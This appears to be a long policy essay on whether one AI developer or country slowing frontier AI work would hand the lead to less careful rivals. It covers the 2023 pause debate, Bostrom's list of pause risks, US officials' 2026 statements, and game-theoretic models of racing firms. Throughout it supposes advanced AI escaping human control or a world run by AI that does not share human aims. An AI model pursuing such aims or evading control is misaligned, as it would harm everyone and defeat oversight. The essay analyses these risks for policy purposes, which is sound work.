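# Would slowing down hand advanced AI to less careful developers?

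## The argument that slowing down helps careless rivals

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Some of the people building these models, and many researchers outside the companies, think that losing control of the next few generations, or misusing them, could do irreversible harm on a very large scale. They usually propose slowing development so that methods for testing and controlling the models can catch up.

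A common objection to slowing down is that rivals may not do the same. If one company holds back, its competitors may not, and if the United States holds back, China may not. A unilateral slowdown, in which one company or country delays or limits its AI development without a matching promise from its rivals, could then leave the most powerful AI with whoever worries least about the danger. The same reasoning helps explain why people who fear AI build it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and calls it reckless to build too quickly. But he also writes that refusing to build the technology would deny humanity its benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

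Put as strongly as possible, the objection has four premises:

1. A rival will continue. The technology has great economic and military value, the basic recipe of data and computing power is no secret, and nobody can force every developer to stop.
2. The rival can take the lead. The slowdown lasts longer than the lead, meaning the time by which the slower developer's models are ahead, or it brings the rival enough customers, staff or chips to close the gap.
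3. The rival is less careful with the technology, or more hostile in what it would do with it.
4. The extra harm to expect from the rival's success is greater than the harm that the waiting developer prevents by using the time for safety work.

It follows that the slowdown leaves the world in more danger than before. The rival doesn't have to be malicious, only less careful than the developer that waits, by enough to outweigh what the waiting achieves. But all four premises must hold. Waiting is not made dangerous by a reckless competitor that cannot catch up, or by a fast one that takes the same precautions. The conclusion is also narrower than people often make it, because it is a reason against slowing for longer than the lead allows, not against using part of the lead. Amodei holds roughly this view. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks democracies can pace their development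 only within the lead that American companies have over China.

### Careless companies and hostile governments

This argument covers two different fears. One is that a company with weak safeguards wins the market, and its model escapes control or helps a criminal build a weapon. The other is that an adversarial government gains decisive power and deliberately harms its own citizens or other countries. Amodei lists the two separately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He then names AI companies as the next tier of risk, because they control the data centres and have daily contact with a vast number of users.

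The version of the argument that concerns rival states depends less on carelessness than one might expect. On this view, a government that tested its models thoroughly and kept them under control would be a more dangerous adversary than a careless one. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on US-China rivalry up to 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that they set the rules, and that they should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This argument would not need to change if Chinese laboratories were as cautious as American ones.

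The company and country versions of the problem also need different remedies. A government can address the company version with a rule that binds every domestic developer, so that no careful firm loses ground to a careless one. No authority can impose such a rule on both the United States and China. Solving the company version can also create the country version, since a law that slowed every American company equally would still be a unilateral slowdown by the United States. Policy writers who take both concerns seriously have to address them together. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, ask that any measure avoid systematically disadvantaging "more cautious labs and countries".

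Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing to China from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate over Facebook's handling of personal data, testified that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Transformer's writer thinks the story of a race with China may misrepresent China's aims, and notes that some who tell it want government contracts or lighter rules. Such motives don't make the argument's premises false, but they are a good reason to check those premises against evidence about Chinese companies rather than take American companies' word for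 them.

### What a developer can hold back

"Slowing down" covers several different acts, and a rival gains something different from each.

A developer can delay training by postponing or interrupting work on a more capable model. This gives up the most, because the company forgoes both the model and what it would have learned from building it, though rivals also have nothing new to copy. Alternatively, it can train the model but delay its release. The company loses sales but keeps the knowledge, and its researchers can use the model in their work. Competitors that rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, have to wait until the release.

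A company can limit access to a model rather than fully release or withhold it. It can give the model only to selected customers, or sell it to the public with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Customers it turns away may go elsewhere, so the main cost is lost revenue.

The last form, which Fist and colleagues prefer, is to move people and chips from making models more capable to making them safer. They would have the government set thresholds for when AI that does AI research becomes severely risky, and give any company whose systems cross one incentives to shift resources away from the most dangerous research. The company would use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster. Because it would keep selling and improving its products, rivals would have less opportunity to gain ground. Even so, the proposal's advocates are not certain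 that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

Any of these can also be a promise made in advance to stop if a model proves dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic made such a pledge and dropped it in February 2026.

### The pause debate of 2023

The argument took its present shape in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied within about a week in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*. They wrote that even a temporary limit would create more strategic problems than it solved for democracies that face authoritarian competitors such as China, that a unilateral halt might erode the advantages democracies already have, and that good actors would need AI to block bad ones. Their historical example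 was the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and pressed on with its programme. Because the Soviet government broke a mutual promise, the example is good evidence on whether a rival would keep an agreement, but it is little help in predicting what happens when one side stops alone. *Stop the AI Pause* also does not try to estimate how much of their lead democracies would lose in six months.

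Other opponents of a pause described how AI development would shift to less careful developers. They thought a worldwide pause was unachievable, because each country would gain so much by refusing to join or by cheating, so they considered a pause in only some Western countries. They expected illegal laboratories to appear in those countries and train models remotely on hardware abroad. They also expected the researchers least worried about safety to take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily while they had the chance. Progress elsewhere would then force the pausing countries to restart in a hurry. No government had tried such a pause, so these were predictions. They also concerned a long legal ban, and a company that delays one model by a month would give researchers no reason to emigrate.

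In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky accepted both the danger of advanced AI and much of the objection to slowing it down. He worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He estimated that if advanced AI came soon, the chance of a world run by AI that does not share human aims was between 10 and 90 per cent. If it had been up to him, the whole world would have paused work on better algorithms and the most useful hardware, as well as the training of larger models.

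He feared a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while others carried on, and researchers might move to those that carried on. A ban on large training runs might still let algorithms and chips improve, so that progress jumped once the ban ended. Badly designed rules might amount to an honour system, under which the people most concerned about risk withdrew from AI development while the less concerned raced ahead. Protective measures would then fall further behind capabilities. This last fear extends the argument about companies to individuals, and it applies even within a single country.

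Despite this argument, Karnofsky thought that an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and no sign of enforcement abroad, provided that it had broad public support. He reasoned that the law would signal to other governments how serious the threat was. Of the four premises, he doubted the one that rivals' behaviour was fixed, since a slowdown might change it. He had very low confidence in his view of the law. He also guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad, because the next president could cancel it.

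### Bostrom's fourteen ways to fail

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the objection its most systematic setting three years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want AI far beyond human ability to arrive. His simplest model supposes that a person has 40 years left to live without it and about 1,400 with it, thanks to the medicine it would make possible. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever

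(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Richer models let safety improve with time and usually favour delays of months or a few years, best taken after the system exists and before its full deployment.

None of these calculations includes rivals, and Bostrom acknowledges that they treat the date as something somebody can choose. He considers competitors only afterwards, in a list of fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. One is the argument of this section, that work might go underground or shift to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Two others also involve rivals. The push for a pause might sharpen competition between countries by drawing attention to how much the technology matters, and the signatories of a treaty might cheat or accuse one another of cheating.

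The remaining eleven would be worries even in a world with a single developer:

- A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, and warnings that no disaster followed might discredit the people who gave them.
- Poor regulation might produce paperwork in place of safety, or exempt the military and so push AI towards weapons.
- The world might suffer a recession, stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced, or build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the ban.
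- Chips and algorithms might improve in the meantime and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended.
- Campaigners might turn to extremism, AI companies might close ranks against safety researchers, or the pause might simply never end.

Bostrom does not assign probabilities to the entries on his list, and he gives no comparable list of ways that continuing at full speed could go wrong. Several entries, such as cheating or a military exemption, describe a pause that fails to stop what it was meant to stop. These are reasons to doubt that a pause would work, but they do not show that the world would be safer without attempting one.

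Bostrom's comparison of different pauses is more useful here than the list of dangers. He finds a unilateral pause relatively attractive, in which a developer with a lead uses some or all of it to take extra precautions while it remains ahead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings in more of the listed dangers. An international ban without tight enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes, and this is where premise three counts most against slowing down. Bostrom draws no policy from any of this. In the note that opens his online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk, which is the main question for readers most concerned about catastrophe.

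### Trump and Bessent in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the American government was giving the state version of this argument as its reason for not slowing down. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an event in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, which read the remark as a reply to Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. According to El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026), he also stated the argument's first premise, that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. He said that even a defence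 budget of 1.5 trillion dollars would not protect a country that had lost this race.

On the same day, at a university in Dallas, Bessent told another audience that China could never overtake the United States. He argued that Chinese companies merely distil American models, and that a pupil who copies a classmate's homework cannot get the higher mark. If he is right, the second premise fails, at least for any lasting lead. The two speeches are partly compatible, since a copier can catch up with a leader who stops advancing. But in Washington Bessent had warned that China could pull away.

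Five days later, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He added that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". By the next day he was calling the fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Anyone who believes this need not weigh the fourth premise, since waiting cannot make anyone safer if there is no danger. This reasoning therefore offers little to people who think the danger is real, who are the people the argument has to persuade.

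David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered the companies differently. He wrote that they set the pace and could slow down by themselves. If they did not want superintelligence, the easiest course was to "agree not to build it". He was dismissing the companies' argument that a careful firm cannot reasonably stop alone. His advice is hard to reconcile with President Trump's position, because if every leading American company followed it, the country would have slowed down and Trump's objection would fully apply.

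### Unilateral and mutual pauses

Most people who campaign for a pause want an international one, whereas this argument is an objection to a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps answering that America must not stop alone. The supporter says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", and the quotations in the piece support him. PauseAI, the largest activist group, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is not for one's own country to stop and fall behind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told Associated Press that he hoped for "mutual slowing" with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*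 (2025) sets out a full plan for such a treaty. It would limit both computing power and research into algorithms, because developers could use progress in one to make up for a cap on the other.

The dialogue's supporter challenges opponents to name anyone who wants America to stop alone. Karnofsky comes closest, because he approves, with reservations, of an American moratorium that might start before any foreign one.

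The four premises therefore do not apply to a mutual pause while the agreement holds and covers every developer able to reach the frontier. They apply again if negotiations fail and one side stops anyway, or if a signatory cheats. They also apply during the talks, and the advocates' own plans allow for such a period. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders agree first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. Amodei would also begin with his own company and end with global coordination. The promises Krueger proposes are conditional, which avoids this problem during the talks if the condition is that competitors stop too. A developer that slows down before its competitors agree is acting alone, and has to fit its slowdown within a lead that Bostrom puts at "a small number of months".

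## When slowing down would raise the total risk

The fourth premise weighs the harm to expect from a rival's success against the harm that waiting prevents. A little algebra turns it into a condition that readers can check against their own estimates. Suppose that a careful developer and a rival are both working towards AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that one of them will get there first. Five probabilities describe the situation:

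- *q*₀ is the chance that the rival gets there first if the careful developer works at full speed, and *q*₁ is the chance if the careful developer slows down.
- *a* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer gets there first at full speed, and *a*′ is the chance if it gets there first after slowing down.
- *b* is the chance of catastrophe if the rival gets there first.

At full speed the total risk is (1 − *q*₀)*a* + *q*₀*b*. After a slowdown it is (1 − *q*₁)*a*′ + *q*₁*b*. Subtract the first sum from the second, rearrange, and slowing down turns out to raise the total risk only when

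(*q*₁ − *q*₀)(*b* − *a*′) > (1 − *q*₀)(*a* − *a*′).

The left side is the risk that slowing down adds. It equals the increase in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in risk between the rival and a careful developer that has taken its time. The right side is the risk that slowing down removes, which equals the careful developer's chance of winning at full speed, multiplied by how much the extra time would lower the risk if it won.

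Slowing down adds no risk if the slowdown fits within the developer's lead, so that *q*₁ equals *q*₀, or if *b* is no higher than *a*′. In either case, any gain in safety makes waiting worthwhile. But if the developer learns nothing useful while it waits, *a*′ equals *a* and waiting has no benefit. Slowing down then raises the total risk whenever the rival is even slightly more dangerous and gains any ground.

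### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning if the careful developer works at full speed and a 40 per cent chance if it slows down. Slowing down also cuts the careful developer's chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins from 10 to 6 per cent, which lowers total risk by 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 percentage points. But the rival's greater chance of winning raises total risk by 0.2 × (*b* − 6) points, where *b* is the rival's percentage chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The two effects are equal when *b* is 22, so slowing down raises total risk only if the rival's chance is above 22 per cent, more than twice the careful developer's at full speed.

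If the slowdown raises the rival's chance of winning to only 30 per cent, the break-even value of *b* rises to 38 per cent. So two people who agree about how reckless the rival is can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much the slowdown would raise its chance of winning.

So far *b* has stayed the same whatever the careful developer does. But a rival under less pressure may spend more time on testing. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Suppose the rival's risk is 25 per cent when the leader goes at full speed and 20 per cent when the leader slows down. The table compares this case with the others, in percentage points of total risk.

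| Case | From the careful developer | From the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, rival's risk 25% | 8.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Slowdown, rival's chance of winning 40%, its risk still 25% | 3.6 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Slowdown, rival's chance of winning 30%, its risk still 25% | 4.2 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| Slowdown, rival's chance of winning 40%, its risk falls to 20% | 3.6 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

If *b* stays at 25 per cent and the rival has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the slowdown makes the world slightly more dangerous. The same slowdown makes the world safer if *b* falls below 23.5 per cent. But *b* could also rise, because a rival that suddenly sees a chance to win might cut more corners.

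### Spending the lead

On this account, a slowdown that fits within the lead has no downside, so the leader can use that time to slow down. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described this strategy as a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of a debate among people worried about AI. He imagined that the West was about to create dangerous AI and China was two years behind. The right length for a pause then seemed to be 1.9999 years, which would give safety researchers as much time as possible while the West still got there first. One leading company could do this without any agreement.

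Nobody knows either number. A developer may not recognise that its next model is the dangerous one, and it can only estimate how far behind its rivals are. Alexander reported that supporters of the idea were therefore very conservative about both the timing and the length of a pause. Uncertainty about the lead doesn't rule out a pause, however. In the example above, with *b* at 25 per cent, slowing down still lowers total risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below about 37 per cent. The careful developer can accept some chance of losing its lead if the extra time reduces its own risk.

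Alexander's reason for pausing late was that researchers learn more about controlling dangerous AI when they have stronger models to study. He also noted that the few such researchers he had asked still had their hands full with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts a value on each month of delay and comes out mostly for pausing early. His model covers an 18-month stretch that begins when AI can do all the programming involved in AI research, and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. A month of pause has a benefit, because what researchers learn in it makes every later model safer. It also has a cost, because the model already in use stays dangerous for another month. The value of the month is

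*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of standing still.

Early in the 18 months, *A* is large and *w* is tiny. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. By month 16, a further month of pausing does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little remains that new knowledge could protect. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 15 per cent if the computing power freed from training goes into safety research. Waiting until about month nine is better only if later research is much more productive and early findings also lose much of their value for stronger models. Even then, the chance is 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

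Gan and Alexander disagree less than it first appears. Gan's "early" pause begins only once AI can automate a large part of AI research, so Gan's argument doesn't support pausing years before then.

Gan also finds that the best choice is either not to pause or to pause for the whole lead. What researchers learn during a pause reduces the danger of waiting and the danger still ahead by the same proportion, so if one month of pausing is worthwhile, the next is too. This result assumes that the length of the lead is known. A developer that overestimates its lead and follows this advice will keep pausing after its lead has run out.

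### How a rival changes the calculation

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has no rival in it, only a deadline that stands for one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that keeps racing. Following estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, it starts six months behind and would need about twelve to catch up with a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower copies much of its progress, and it has less to copy as it draws close. If *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own when the leader stops, the time to catch up is longer than the lead by a factor of

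(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If the follower copies nothing, the factor is 1, so a six-month lead allows a six-month pause. If the follower copies four-fifths of its progress, the factor is about 2.

In this scenario, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and spends them on safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent. If it instead uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, the risk is 71 per cent and it also loses its lead.

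In Gan's model, two other ways of slowing down raise the chance of catastrophe when a rival is racing. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes the leader slow just enough to stay below a limit. The other is a rule that the leader must use older models for its research. Without the rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68. With the rival racing, the chance rises from 80 per cent to 97 under the ceiling and 87 under the rule about older models. Both rules delay the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, so the follower catches up just as its own models become most dangerous. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the total risk in the race and 47 under the ceiling. A rule that lowers the risk from one country alone can therefore raise the total risk, and whether it does depends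 heavily on when the delay falls.

Gan's figures, like the break-even condition, depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive action. If the follower instead carries on and can still cause a catastrophe, a lead is worth much less: the race ends badly 99 per cent of the time, and the leader's pause reduces that only to 94. The starting figure of 75 per cent is also a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians between 5 and 10 per cent. It is safer to rely on the direction of his model's results than on their size.

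### The objection that an early pause wastes the lead

Some people who would support a pause under an international agreement oppose an early one by the United States alone. They argue that the closer the race is when AI becomes dangerous, the less time anyone has to stop and fix a fault. A country that uses up its lead while models are still fairly harmless gains little safety, and then reaches the dangerous stage with no lead over its rival.

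This objection mostly concerns *a*′. Suppose an early pause lowers the careful developer's risk from 10 per cent to 9, instead of to 6, and the rival's chance of winning still rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The break-even value of *b* then drops from 22 per cent to 13, so the pause raises the total risk even if the rival is only a little more dangerous than a careful developer working at full speed.

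One reply to this objection is that a pause also slows a rival that is copying the leader, so the gap closes by less than the length of the pause. Another is that a rival with less reason to hurry might choose to slow down. People who make the objection accept that both are possible, but expect the gap to narrow on balance. They add that the rival's delay would come mostly early on, when delay matters least.

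*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a strategy for two competing firms that saves the lead for later. The leading firm races until its models are a chosen distance beyond the safe point, the limit of what current safety methods can handle, then pauses until the safety methods or the other firm catches up. The firm behind always races. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond the safe point, in which case both race. This fits the warning about wasted slack, because the firms race when they are level and far beyond the safe point, where a leader would most want time to spare.

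Alexander concluded that he would consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one designed not to put America behind hostile countries. The condition supports his view of how long the weaker pause should last, but the argument about slack is a reason not to start it too soon.

### Comparing the worst cases

Slowing down and racing could both end in catastrophe, so the choice between them depends on how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. People who oppose slowing down often argue from its worst possible result, as Bessent did when he warned that there would be no day after tomorrow if China won. That outcome is possible and would be terrible. But if the careful developer races and wins, it could lose control of a system it hadn't had time to understand. In the worked example, that loss of control accounts for 8 of the 13 points of risk at full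 speed. The other 5 come from the rival, which may win however fast the careful developer goes.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a wager that developers can limit the danger from AI that pursues its own aims, despite having done less work on the problem. It draws on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe while its models stay within the range that current methods can control. Researchers can widen that range and test how close the models are to its edge. But these tests help only if the developer can stop when the results are bad. A developer committed to racing has given up much of the value of its safety research, and its *a* is higher than its spending on safety would suggest.

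According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), government officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought that lagging behind a rival was unacceptable. Accepting that risk would make sense only if falling behind brought a similar chance of something as bad, or a larger chance of something less bad. To judge that, officials would have to estimate both risks.

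The scale of a possible disaster may not restrain the racers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a failure of advanced AI harms winner and loser alike. The harm therefore enters every player's calculation in the same form and cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, however large the disaster. It cancels only if the term is identical for both choices. If waiting makes the disaster less likely, as it does whenever *a*′ is below *a*, a larger disaster is a stronger reason to wait.

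### What counts as a loss

So far, the condition has counted every catastrophe as equally bad. That works if the worry is a careless company, but not if it is a hostile government, which would be dangerous even with its AI under control. If *b* is only the chance of losing control, a cautious but hostile government has a low *b*, so the condition will never show that it is a mistake to slow down and let that government gain ground.

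To include both fears, split *b* into two parts:

*b* = *c* + *wh*.

Here *c* is the chance that the rival loses control, *h* is the chance that it keeps control and uses it to rule others, and *w* is how bad such rule would be relative to a loss of control, with 1 meaning equally bad. Suppose that *c* is 10 per cent, the same as for the careful developer at full speed, and that *h* is 40 per cent. The break-even value of *b* is 22 per cent, so slowing down raises the total loss only if *w* is above 0.3.

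Choosing *w* is a value judgement. A loss of control might kill everyone, or end human control over the future for good. Rule by a hostile government would leave people alive, and some such governments have fallen, though one with far better AI than anyone else's might be much harder to remove. Gan's model of agreements between countries illustrates how heavily a state might weigh control. He values survival at 1 and control over the rival at a further 4, which makes living under the rival 80 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, but he says no evidence guides these numbers. With *w* at 0.8, *b* in the example above becomes 42 per cent, far above the break-even point. Somebody who thought extinction ten times worse than foreign domination would set *w* at 0.1, get a *b* of 14 per cent, and therefore favour the slowdown.

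Anyone who counts the risk of domination by the rival also has to add to *a* and *a*′ the chance that the careful developer, or its government, uses the technology to rule others. Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, raised a concern about China that also belongs on the careful developer's side of the condition. He worried less about worse values or poorer safety in Chinese laboratories than about the number of leading laboratories, because he thought that more of them, in more countries, would find it harder to cooperate and avoid a race near the end. If so, a strong rival close behind would raise the danger even if the careful developer won. Evidence about how thoroughly rivals test their models bears on *c* but does not settle *h* or *w*.

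## How rivals respond when one developer slows

How much ground a rival gains when one developer slows depends partly on how the rival responds. It may carry on as before, speed up to use the opening, or ease off because the leader is no longer pulling away. Climate economists measure a similar effect, called carbon leakage. When some countries cut their emissions, emissions elsewhere may rise because factories move to places with looser rules and because lower demand makes fuel cheaper. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them.

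The same ratio works for AI development:

leakage rate = progress that rivals add because of the slowdown ÷ progress that the slowing developer gives up.

If a developer gives up twelve months of progress and its rivals together make three extra months of progress as a result, the leakage rate is 25 per cent. At zero, rivals carry on as before, and at 100 per cent they make up everything the developer gave up. A negative rate means that rivals slow down too, so total progress falls by more than the developer gave up.

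Suppose that a month of the rivals' progress adds *k* times as much danger as a month of the careful developer's, and that the dangers from different developers add up. Slowing down then raises the total danger only if the leakage rate multiplied by *k* is more than 1. With leakage of 25 per cent, the rivals' progress would have to be more than four times as dangerous per month. If leakage is zero or negative, slowing down would not raise the total danger, however careless the rivals were. Unlike the break-even condition, this rule leaves out the possibility that whoever finishes first can end the danger from everyone else. In that case, losing the lead matters even if no rival speeds up.

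Carbon leakage is usually positive, meaning that cuts in one place raise emissions elsewhere, but it can be negative. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, found that an industry facing a carbon tax may replace fuel with so many clean inputs that it draws resources away from other industries, which then shrink and emit less. The AI counterpart would be a company that moves into safety research and hires people who would otherwise have built more capable models for its competitors.

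### A race between equally careful companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how competing companies would respond if one of them slowed. He starts with three companies, each with its own models and compute, and each company's compute doubles every six months. They race over the same 18-month period as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. At full speed, each company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

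Each company picks one research share and keeps it throughout. Halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the 18 months to just 22 or so, because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the 5 per cent share cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, so a slower race is safer. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred already. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole race, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three.

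The companies also compete for commercial leadership. The winner gets a prize worth Π, and each company also has a value *B* that it keeps whether it wins or loses, unless there is a catastrophe. Each month that a company arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ at 0.075. A company that arrived a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrived together.

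### The racing hurdle

Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. Suppose that one of *N* tied companies considers reaching advanced AI a month sooner.

- Its models account for only one *N*th of the industry's danger, so hurrying adds *V*/*N* to the hazard that it faces.
- Its income arrives a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
- Its chance of winning, 1/*N*, rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of everything the company expects to own, this gain is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

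The company stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains. Multiplying through by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least that much hazard. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, they all arrive together and nobody's odds change. The companies together bear all the danger, so the hurdle is just *r*. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not change the racing hurdle in Gan's model.

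With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for nearly all of it, but this follows from Gan's choice of κ, which he set so that the companies would settle on a 50 per cent research share. The figures still show that impatience and each company's indifference to the danger it imposes on the others could not explain so fast a race unless a head start were worth a great deal.

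The table shows results for several cases. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 20 months for the restrained company's rivals, and the other figures come directly from him.

| Case | Research share of compute | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company keeps to the common rule's pace, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and about 20 | 57% |
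| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

### One company slows alone

In the second row of the table, one company almost stops its capability research and the other two choose their best response, which is to cut their own research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule at the same pace would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction. If the company cuts its research share to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 per cent, three-tenths of the reduction from a common rule at that share.

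Most of the improvement comes from the company that slows. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's hazard formula would put the chance of catastrophe at about 61 per cent, so their response accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points. The improvement is modest because the rivals generate two-thirds of the hazard. When the chance of catastrophe is as high as 75 per cent, removing the slowing company's third still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not.

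The leakage rate in this example is negative, at about −8 per cent, because the restrained company finishes 51 months later than it would have and each of its rivals finishes about two months later. The rate lies between −8 and −10 per cent at every level of restraint that Gan tests. The rivals' response looks larger when measured in research compute. Together they give up 30 percentage points, compared with the first company's 50, but cuts of that size delay a fast-moving company only slightly.

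In Gan's model, the rivals slow down because they are now effectively in a two-way contest. A company that is four years behind has almost no chance of winning the prize, so each of the other two can lose it to only one competitor. Each also expects to own more than before, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. By the model's formula, their hurdle falls only slightly, from about 8.3 to 7.5 per cent a month, and they still ignore most of the danger they create.

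### When rivals speed up instead

Rivals do not always respond this way. When one company eases off slightly, each of the others has a better chance of winning, and this has two opposite effects. A company with a middling chance gains more from an extra month of speed than one with a poor chance, which is a reason to hurry. But a company that already expects to win has more to lose in a catastrophe, and the same gain in its chances adds proportionately less to what it expects to own. Gan shows that, starting from a level race, rivals slow down if

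Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two companies, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always eases off. With three companies the prize has to be worth more than 3 times *B*, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

In Gan's model, rivals are less likely to speed up in response to one developer's slowdown when the prize for winning is large, contrary to the intuition about markets that are close to winner-takes-all. However, a large prize also makes everyone race harder to begin with. A small slowdown by one company is more likely to make the others accelerate when there are more companies near the frontier.

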